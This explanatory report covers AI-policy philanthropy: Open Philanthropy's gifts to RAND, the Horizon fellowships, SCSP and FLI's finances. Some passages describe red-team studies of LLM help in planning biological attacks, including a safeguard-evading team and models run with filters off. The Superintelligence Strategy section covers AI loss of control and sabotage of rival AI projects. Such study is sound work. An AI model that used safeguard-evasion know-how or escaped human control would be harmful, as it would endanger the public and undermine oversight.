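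RAND also received biosecurity money from a different part of Open Philanthropy's budget. Open Philanthropy lists an undated $14 million gift for biosecurity research and training. Politico reported a $10 million biosecurity gift in May 2023, which may be an earlier figure for the same money. Published totals for 2023 disagree because they count different gifts. Politico's "more than $15 million" combined the first AI gift with the biosecurity gift, while the $16 million in a later Senate letter combined the two AI gifts.

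### Money at one person's discretion

Open Philanthropy had funded RAND before, through a conventional grant for a specific report whose delivery it could check. *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes how a grantee told Open Philanthropy in June 2014 about a time-sensitive opportunity to fund research for the state of Vermont. Open Philanthropy talked to RAND's Beau Kilmer, made the grant in July, and later looked at media coverage of the finished report.

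By contrast, Open Philanthropy described the AI gifts through May 2025 as money "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion," or used nearly the same words, and reported what he had decided to do with it. It explained the first gift in one published sentence, which said that it had been impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and that it thought RAND was well placed to use the money. It didn't give a theory like Danzig's or list any reservations.

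In 2019 Open Philanthropy had warned that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET's plans if Matheny left. Its gift to RAND also depended on him, because the money was to be spent at his discretion. Muehlhauser, who recommended most of these gifts, had worried about sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an action will do more good than harm. A discretionary gift leaves that uncertainty unresolved and lets someone whose judgment the funder trusts decide how to spend the money.

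Open Philanthropy didn't choose the projects, which makes it harder to argue that it dictated RAND's conclusions. This is a much weaker defense against the charge that donors shape an institution's agenda, because Open Philanthropy knew Matheny's interests very well by 2023 and filed the gifts under "potential risks from advanced AI" before anyone at RAND had spent them.

Matheny put much of the money into the training program and RAND's Pardee graduate school, which were meant to produce policy specialists, much as CSET had. The research fund was to give policymakers information they need about "emerging technology and security priorities." He also used part of the October 2023 gift for a new China studies center. Such a center is a little odd in a budget for AI risk, but understanding China is as necessary for negotiating with Beijing as for outcompeting it.

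The Technology and Security Policy Center received the whole August 2024 gift and became RAND's main center for AI work. At least one donor from the cooperation-first side also funded it. Jaan Tallinn gave it about $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, even though his FLI colleague Max Tegmark had criticized "entente" thinking at RAND.

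### A test of AI help in planning a biological attack

In 2023 many people in AI policy feared that chatbots would help terrorists make biological weapons. Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested one part of this fear at RAND in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) by examining whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, makes an attack plan more workable than the internet alone does.

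The researchers formed 12 teams of three, ideally with a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew LLMs. Each team played a malicious group in one of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two LLMs. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

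Eight experts, half of them in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, met to argue about the highest and lowest, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biological score by its operational score and took the square root, so that a low score on either counted against a plan more than it would in an ordinary average. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which made its overall score 2.37 instead of 2.88.

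Teams without a model averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for teams with one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to carry out. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but its users spent time coaxing answers out of it and checking them.

Twelve teams is a very small sample. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the results are compatible with models making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The makeup of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. Two extra teams that had models but little knowledge of biology or LLMs received the lowest and third-lowest of the 15 scores. An extra team of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards received the highest, but Mouton and colleagues credited its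 diligent reading of published research. That team also skipped the final round of scoring, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of summer 2023 could not usefully help someone plan a biological attack. They didn't measure how far short the models fell, and they told readers to keep monitoring the risk.

This result was awkward for some of RAND's people. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had testified to a Senate panel in September 2023 about existential risks from AI, with an emphasis on biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Four months later, RAND published evidence that one of the most discussed dangers hadn't yet arrived. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*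 (2026) repeats the organization's standard assurance that donors have no influence over its findings. The biological study is decent evidence for that, but weaker evidence that donors don't influence which questions RAND chooses to study.

### Later evidence on biological risk

The first follow-up studies mostly agreed with RAND. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, but the effect wasn't statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that experiments like these measure access to information, not the ability to make anything dangerous. At the end of that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reported that no study comparing LLMs with the internet had yet found a significant increase in risk.

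The models then improved greatly. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited a study which found that language models could troubleshoot virology procedures better than 94% of the experts tested, but it still called the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested. RAND's researchers also tested leading models on biological and chemical knowledge and found substantial expertise that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, according to *BioTIER* (2026).

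A model's expertise doesn't automatically pass to its user. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading models with the safety filters turned off. They attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

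But so few people finished that the comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The group with AI models did better at four of the five tasks. A statistical model pooling all the data estimated that group's success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from about a quarter lower to 2.6 times as high.

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting as much from them as they could have.

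RAND tested planning, which is closer to Zhang's tasks than to laboratory work. Its result was a reasonable assessment of the models of 2023, but it isn't grounds for reassurance about the models of late 2026.

### Politico and the Horizon fellowships

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the RAND gifts to wide attention. Much of the article concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays specialists to work in government for a year or more. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

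Each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two important congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the story in Fortune, described Horizon as "covertly wielding influence." This overstated the secrecy, since Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's website.

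Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the conflict-of-interest charge most directly. He said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and that the AI industry was in effect placing its own staff in Congress. Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, but it had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-person board while recommending gifts to RAND, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

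The critics' main example was licensing, which Matheny and Alstott both wanted the government to require for developing advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would protect their dominance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the network was drawing Congress's attention away from the harms of AI already in use. He compared the network to the one Eric Schmidt had built in Washington.

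Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," although it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

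Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and he called the idea that money motivated anyone "misguided." He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and give smaller companies an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he later moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

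RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis. He also said RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust and believed he had no financial stake in the company. Anthropic later announced that Matheny had stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

The charge of financial self-interest looks weak. Moskovitz was giving away far more than he could plausibly have gained from a licensing rule, and there is no sign that the fellows or researchers acted to benefit Anthropic. The concern about agenda-setting is harder to dismiss, since funding can narrow a debate without anyone changing a finding. Bordelon said in an interview, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area of work. He thought its money made think tanks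 converge on existential risk and discouraged skeptics from speaking on the record.

Bordelon's critics complained about "AI apocalypse," not about hostility to China. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused instead on fellows who had worked on chip restrictions against China, including one whom Horizon described as "supporting export controls." An unnamed source told the paper that the fellows disagreed about such controls. Nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones.

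### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and safety test results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Safety advocates had obtained one of their main requests as a national-security measure.

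RAND had been involved for months. On April 19, the month of the first Open Philanthropy gift, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, stressed that it was "not a RAND report," and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the document wasn't final. The timing suggests that Alstott held these views before the money could have had much effect.

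At an internal meeting in October, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an important White House action due the following week. Politico published a second investigation in December. It also obtained a recording of a meeting at which employees expressed concern about RAND's AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and pays a lot of attention to existential risk.

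Accounts differ on how much of the order RAND wrote. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony.

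Cruz's letter is a hostile source. He called the order part of a plan to control speech, and he described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies, which it isn't. The overlap he identified does fit Politico's account, but it doesn't prove that RAND changed the administration's mind. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House shortly before, and Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought from CSET, was still there. RAND's advisers and the officials they advised had much the same outlook, so RAND probably contributed details and speed more than the basic idea.

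The CSET advice that most visibly became policy was about keeping China behind. At RAND, a safety proposal also became policy, but through an executive order, which the next president could cancel without Congress. Two RAND researchers pointed out that risk in April 2024 and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

### RAND's AI work after the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months.

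RAND's AI program survived, and Open Philanthropy gave it $12.5 million more that year. Most of the money was for Canary, which RAND runs with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The two groups look for dangerous abilities in models before release and share their methods and results. Canary already had a larger backer, a group of donors working through TED, the conference organization. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million from these donors, including about $17 million for METR. RAND's *Canary* also lists RAND's discretionary research funds as a source of support for related work.

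The Technology and Security Policy Center no longer exists under that name. RAND used its work and that of the Meselson Center, another RAND research group, to build a new Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The new center studies how to protect advanced models from theft, how governments can use computing power as a policy tool, and how to prevent biological disasters. Donors still support much of its research, and its researchers still choose many of the questions they study. Matheny was still RAND's president in April 2026, when it announced three new trustees, two of them from national security or nuclear security.

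Some recent work has little to do with beating China. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 exercises in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from advanced AI. They had to consider what governments would need if public trust, the economy and technical control all began to fail. Such exercises can reveal missing plans before a crisis, though they can't show how likely one is.

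For its 2026 study of AGI forecasting, RAND sought comments from people who disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. It also thanked Richard Danzig, whose warning about technological superiority had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to start backing Matheny.

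## Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project

In October 2021, Eric Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which advises the US government on how to beat China in AI and other technologies. Schmidt thinks security institutions worry too little about staying ahead, whereas Open Philanthropy funded them partly because it thought they worried too much about it. Among donors who also fund AI safety, his support for SCSP is the clearest case of giving that puts competition first. Another of his organizations funds technical safety research, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper warning that a rush to build superintelligence would provoke sabotage.

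### A private successor to a government commission

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In its interim report in November 2019, the commission wrote that AI "cannot be separated from emerging strategic competition with China," and it published a 756-page final report in 2021. Congress passed many of the commission's legislative recommendations into law, according to *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI in 2023. Ylli Bajraktari had been the commission's executive director, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success.

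The commission closed in October 2021, but its staff kept working, now with Schmidt's own money, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* reported that month. SCSP hired at least a dozen of them and made Bajraktari its chief executive. According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), its board consisted of Schmidt, Work and three others:

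- Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense for policy
- Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser
- Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee

The board is bipartisan, but apart from Schmidt himself everyone on it came from defense and national security.

SCSP took its name and model from the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Rockefeller's panels studied the country's main problems during the Cold War and influenced both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns. Kissinger urged Schmidt and Bajraktari to repeat the exercise. Bajraktari has said the founders liked the original's "focus on a competitor."

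### SCSP's place in Schmidt's philanthropy

In its 2021 press release, SCSP called itself a subsidiary of Schmidt's foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, which summarizes the fund's tax filing for 2022, lists SCSP as one of the fund's programs. The others include a talent program for teenagers and a group that starts scientific research organizations. SCSP's chief executive earned $579,500 in 2022.

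SCSP's spending is included in the total for its parent fund, which spent $313 million in 2024 and held assets of $1.59 billion, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. The spending figure is a very loose upper limit on what SCSP costs, but the fund is large enough to support a think tank indefinitely without outside money, a security CSET never had.

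Schmidt is also much closer to SCSP than Open Philanthropy was to CSET or RAND. He founded, funds and chairs the organization, which exists to promote his geopolitical views, and he signs the introductions to its reports.

### The case for mobilization by 2030

SCSP set out its strategy in *Vision for Competitiveness* (May 2024), which is modeled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that called for a military buildup and the worldwide containment of the Soviet Union. SCSP treats China as the main adversary and groups it with Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors."

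SCSP expects AI to speed up progress in biotechnology, advanced networks, computing, energy and manufacturing. It thinks the countries that combine these technologies best will lead the world economy and decide whether democratic or authoritarian values shape how people use them. It argues that "success between 2025 and 2030 is critical" because the technologies are advancing now and China is determined to dominate them.

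In SCSP's detailed description of losing, China captures trillions of dollars from the next wave of technologies, its digital networks span the globe, the US military loses its technological advantage, and democracy retreats. Its description of winning is mostly the reverse. Democracies become the most prosperous countries, with secure supply chains and an open internet, and their inventions deter adversaries from attacking. The United States would have to maintain this position indefinitely, which partly answers Gwern's question about what a winner would do next.

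The deadline is harder to defend. SCSP itself says that China's population is shrinking and that its economy may never become the world's largest. If so, waiting partly favors the United States, and it can be somewhat cautious. SCSP replies that a China under this pressure might become more aggressive. That is a decent reason to strengthen deterrence soon, but a much weaker reason to hurry toward AGI.

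SCSP considers three courses of action for the United States: carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world, and mobilizing the "technological, economic, and military strength of the free world." It recommends the third and does not include a negotiated slowdown in AI among the options.

SCSP wants federal research and development spending to reach 1% of GDP by 2030, up from 0.73% in 2022. At the size of the 2023 economy, that increase would be about $74 billion a year. It also wants $32 billion for non-defense AI research in 2026, a target it inherited from the commission. It proposes a new Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to set national strategy, and another new office to compare American and foreign technology. In his Senate statement, Bajraktari also said that the vice president should chair the council and that the country should admit more skilled immigrants.

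SCSP proposes a national task force on AGI, drawn from government, industry, universities and civil society. It would find out what the United States needs to build AGI, prepare society for its effects, propose rules for it, and coordinate with allies.

### Safety in SCSP's reports

In about three pages on the path to AGI, the *Vision* describes systems that pursue goals, remember what they have done and act in the world, but it doesn't consider whether people might lose control of one. The closest it comes is a footnote saying that interactions between AI agents from different developers "could be catastrophic." SCSP expects terms of service and licensing agreements to prevent this, at least at first. The main text says the discussion of AGI must not "predominantly focus on the risks," since America's rivals want to reach AGI first.

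SCSP pays more attention to misuse. It warns that AI could make biological weapons easier to create, and that a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It wants regulators to concentrate on the uses of AI with the largest consequences, good or bad, and to leave most others alone. Bajraktari told the Senate that existing agencies should regulate AI sector by sector, perhaps with a central authority to fill the gaps later. This is more regulation than Schmidt wanted in December 2021, when he asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens," and warned that rules would slow American companies while China pressed on.

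SCSP's later work has moved further from safety. *Offset-X Evolved* (2025) updates SCSP's military strategy and repeats its mission to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030." Other reports from 2025 cover espionage with AI, Chinese electric cars, commercial space companies and the supply chain for fusion energy. In 2026 SCSP was running commissions on robotics and quantum technology and had published a study of how AI might change the work of Army officers.

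SCSP's 2026 memo *The Open Frontier* returns to the subject of published weights. NewsUSA's sponsored article *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default* (2026) summarizes the memo's argument that the United States should support more open models of its own, because software developers are turning to China's cheap, downloadable ones, much as many countries once bought their wireless networks from Huawei. SCSP wants the government to regulate models based on their capabilities and uses, not simply on whether their weights are public. In 2024 it worried both about dangerous open models and about overregulating them. By 2026 Chinese competition seems to have made the second worry the stronger one.

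In December 2026 SCSP and the chip company Nvidia published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of their joint task force on work. It finds no mass unemployment from AI so far but advises preparing for worse. Its most interesting proposal is to choose measurable warning signs in advance, such as a certain level of job losses, and to expand help for workers automatically if those signs appear. The same method would suit catastrophic risks, since it lets people who disagree about a danger agree on what would count as evidence of it. The task force's 19 recommendations are about jobs, education, data and access to AI.

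### Schmidt's other writing and grants

Schmidt's own writing is more open to cooperation than SCSP's. In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), Schmidt argued that rivals should explore limits on destabilizing military AI "even as they compete." He suggested some form of arms control or, if that was too ambitious, smaller confidence-building steps. The United States could first talk with China or Russia about what each side was doing, then reaffirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and ask other states to promise the same.

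Schmidt thought it difficult or impossible, with 2022 technology, to verify that a country did not have a particular AI system, and he called for research on the problem. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads, but AI systems change, are easy to copy and can run on fairly small machines. Schmidt also wanted the United States to keep working with China where their interests overlapped, while separating the two countries' technology industries in other areas.

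Schmidt's largest direct contribution to safety is through Schmidt Sciences, which in February 2025 announced $10 million for 27 projects in what it calls AI safety science. The recipients were mostly academics, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies attacks that make models ignore their safeguards. The program pays for research into why AI systems behave unsafely and how to test them, which companies have less reason to fund when it won't improve their next product. An older Schmidt program, AI2050, promised $125 million over five years for research on a list of hard problems. Only part of that money goes to safety, because keeping very capable AI under human control is just one problem on the list.

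### The deterrence argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a three-part strategy to deter states from racing to superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthen American industry and defense. The first part drew most of the attention because it describes a world in which no country can safely try to win the race.

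The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that built superintelligence first might gain such a large military advantage that no other country could resist it.
2. It might also lose control of the system. The danger is greatest if AI takes over AI research and improves itself faster than people can supervise, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion."
3. Rivals therefore face disaster whether the project succeeds or fails, and they have a strong reason to stop it before it is finished.
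4. They have the means. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, damage its power supply or, in the last resort, bomb its data centers.
5. Every state can foresee this, so none has much to gain by making a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already roughly describes the position of the major powers. To make it stable, they want states to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how a response would escalate. They also want states to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to allow some form of inspection.

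The earlier two-state example shows why the threat might work. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, a state that races alone expects a payoff of 80, compared with 47.5 if both sides hold back. Suppose its rival has some chance of wrecking the project and leaving it with nothing. Once that chance is above about 41%, the racer expects less than 47.5 and does better to hold back. This doesn't require either side to trust the other's promises.

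But the result depends heavily on how much a state loses if its attempt fails. If a sabotaged state can rebuild and still expects 30, the chance of sabotage has to be above 65% to deter it. If it can return to the 47.5 it would have had anyway, no chance of sabotage will deter it, because it loses nothing by trying. Nuclear retaliation leaves an attacker much worse off than before, while a ruined training run might set a country back by only a few months.

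### Objections to MAIM

One of the main objections, made by the forecaster Peter Wildeford in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), is that progress toward superintelligence is harder to see than a nuclear attack because it happens inside computers. A state might strike because of a false alarm or discover the real project too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on espionage to solve this problem, since AI companies are hard to seal off from foreign intelligence services. However, it also recommends that companies protect their models from theft by terrorists, and better security against thieves will usually hinder spies too.

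David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposed red line is too vague and may come too late. AI already does some AI research, and there is no single day when it goes from helping with the work to taking it over. If the last stage is fast, rivals may have very little time to notice, deliberate and act. He wanted states to draw the line earlier, at activities they can observe more easily.

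Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence has always operated under uncertainty. In their view, the risk that a rival will respond can be enough to deter a government, and states can clarify their red lines and improve inspections over time. This is a good reply to critics who demand certainty, but it is less convincing when a leader expects to win quickly and hopes the other side will hesitate.

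Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country is also an act of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors would begin with covert sabotage and escalate only if it failed, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. MAIM is also more like an attack on a weapons program than like mutual assured destruction, and such attacks have a mixed record. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret with more people and money.

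Even so, the paper departs from SCSP's usual message. In 2024, SCSP cited the Manhattan Project as an example of the national effort AGI might require. A year later, Schmidt and his co-authors argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm China and invite the attacks it was supposed to make irrelevant. They still wanted American strength, including more domestic chip manufacturing, but they no longer treated a decisive lead as the way to be safe, which brought Schmidt much closer to Danzig on that point.

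### Schmidt's investments in China

Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, an April 2024 investigation by a watchdog group, accused Schmidt of warning Washington about Chinese AI while cultivating ties to the companies that build it. In 2019, while Schmidt chaired the government's AI commission, the foundation that later housed SCSP put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse had invested in Alibaba and Baidu and led a $55 million funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use. It had also set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" in a passage about competing with China.

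The watchdog also obtained emails about a trip Schmidt made to China in November 2019. An employee of his private venture asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity," and a research director replied that the staff would be happy to help. The emails don't show what the staff recommended. Federal ethics rules bar officials in Schmidt's position from using subordinates' work time for private purposes, so the request was at least questionable. During the trip, Schmidt met two investors in Chinese AI and a former deputy foreign minister, Fu Ying. According to a Chinese university's summary, he told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

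SCSP declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures, the private venture, didn't respond. The closest thing to an answer is *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, which Schmidt signed in May 2023 before testifying to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that he had many investments, some of them as a passive partner in funds managed by others. He didn't name Hillhouse, but he listed several companies in which he was a director, officer or adviser, including Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military.

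The most dramatic charge, that Chinese AI companies "may" indirectly fund SCSP, is a minor concern because the sums are small. The foundation's most recent filing at the time valued the holding at just over $16 million, slightly less than the foundation had paid and about 1% of the $1.59 billion it held in 2024. Meeting Chinese officials and investors is also consistent with Schmidt's published view that the two countries should compete and keep talking.

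Schmidt's American investments create a more ordinary conflict of interest. SCSP asks the government to spend far more on AI and to be the first customer for new technologies, and Schmidt, its chairman, has stakes in companies that could benefit. This doesn't show that he holds his views for money, but officials should know about it when they read SCSP's advice, and his disclosure to them was incomplete.

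### Whether this is AI safety funding

Schmidt's defenders could reasonably say that all of this work is AI safety work. Anyone who thinks the worst likely outcome is a dictatorship with the most powerful AI should regard an American lead as protection against catastrophe. On that view, SCSP works on the biggest risk, and Schmidt Sciences works on another. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats both loss of control and Chinese dominance as serious risks and seeks a policy that addresses both.

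This answer defines AI safety so broadly that it excludes almost nothing. If keeping ahead of China counts as AI safety, then so do fighter aircraft and most of the Pentagon's research budget. The term would no longer distinguish worry about what AI might do from worry about who will own it.

A better test is whether each program would keep its purpose if everyone learned tomorrow that AI could never cause an accident or escape human control. The 27 projects at Schmidt Sciences would lose much of theirs. SCSP could still publish nearly all the same reports, including those on robots, fusion and electric cars. By that test, Schmidt is a safety funder through Schmidt Sciences, and SCSP is a competitiveness institute that sometimes discusses safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* would lose only part of its argument, because a state would still fear a rival's perfectly obedient superintelligence.

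## The Future of Life Institute after the Buterin donation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is much less closely tied to its main donor than SCSP is to Eric Schmidt. That donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has no seat on FLI's board, and in March 2026 he publicly criticized what it had become. FLI also disagrees with SCSP about China. Its president, Max Tegmark, thinks nobody can win a race to AGI.

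### The sale of the Shiba Inu tokens

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin half of their tokens to publicize it. The price soared, and his tokens were soon worth over $1 billion on paper, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. Buterin expected a crash and hurried to get rid of them. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, reported that he sold some for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He split the remaining tokens equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India.

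The paper value was misleading because there were so few buyers, and a large sale in such a market usually drives the price down long before the seller has finished. Buterin thought FLI would raise between $10 million and $25 million, but it raised about $500 million.

FLI's tax returns are consistent with that figure. FLI valued the tokens at $665.8 million, and ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If nearly all of that loss came from the tokens, FLI sold them for about $542 million. Its total revenue in 2020 was $482,479.

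### The transfer to related organizations

FLI's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. It made grants of $372.7 million and lost $150.8 million on its investments.

Just over half of the grant money went to two new organizations that FLI's own leaders help run. The larger one, the Lightcone Foundation, received $162.6 million in 2022. Its first tax return, reproduced on the nonprofit tax data site Siviq, covers that year and records $162,587,667 from related organizations. Kindora, a website for people seeking grants, wrongly dates the payment to 2025 on its *Future of Life Institute* page. In 2025, money was flowing from Lightcone back to FLI.

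FLI also gave $25 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation, which Cause IQ dates to 2022 as well. FLI's summary accounts don't list the recipients of the other $185 million or so.

Lightcone had four directors in 2022: Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn. All four were also on FLI's board, and Lightcone counted only one of them as independent. Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund, an account that lets the donor recommend gifts later, and ended the year with $147.7 million.

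The figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* dates Lightcone's first two payments to 2026, but the sums match gifts of investments that FLI recorded in 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from Lightcone | $4.3 million | $21.1 million | $45.2 million |
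| Grants to other charities | $9.2 million | $7.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Marketing and communications | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Payroll | $2.6 million | $3.6 million | $5.0 million |
| Total spending | $16.3 million | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |

FLI's auditors noted that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025. That donor was Lightcone, which holds money that FLI gave it and whose board includes FLI's executive director, Aguirre. All other donors together contributed $36,821. FLI is therefore spending its own savings and has little need to please anyone outside its own circle, whereas most charities with one dominant donor risk that donor dictating terms or leaving.

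The 2025 payment was almost a third of what Lightcone held at the end of 2022, so FLI probably can't keep spending at that rate for long without good investment returns or new donors.

Kindora lists a further $6.5 million from FLI to Lightcone. The money almost certainly belongs to 2023, because Lightcone's 2022 return doesn't include it and it is too large to fit beside FLI's known grants for 2024. If so, most of FLI's "grants to other charities" in 2023 went to a related body, and its giving to unrelated organizations has grown more steeply than the table suggests.

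### What FLI's grants paid for

In 2021, the Future of Life Institute announced the first use of Buterin's gift, a $25 million program to reduce existential risks. The institute promised "Shiba Inu Grants" for research and education, and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" for students and young researchers, including three years of funding for computer scientists working on AI safety.

Three of the program's four areas concerned cooperation. FLI wanted to support institutions that improve communication between countries, develop goals that rival countries could share, and discourage threats to cooperation, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons and "hyper-nationalism and jingoism." Its stated reason was that "technology is not a zero-sum game," and that humanity would most likely succeed or fail together. FLI held this view before ChatGPT existed and before competition with China dominated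 AI policy in Washington.

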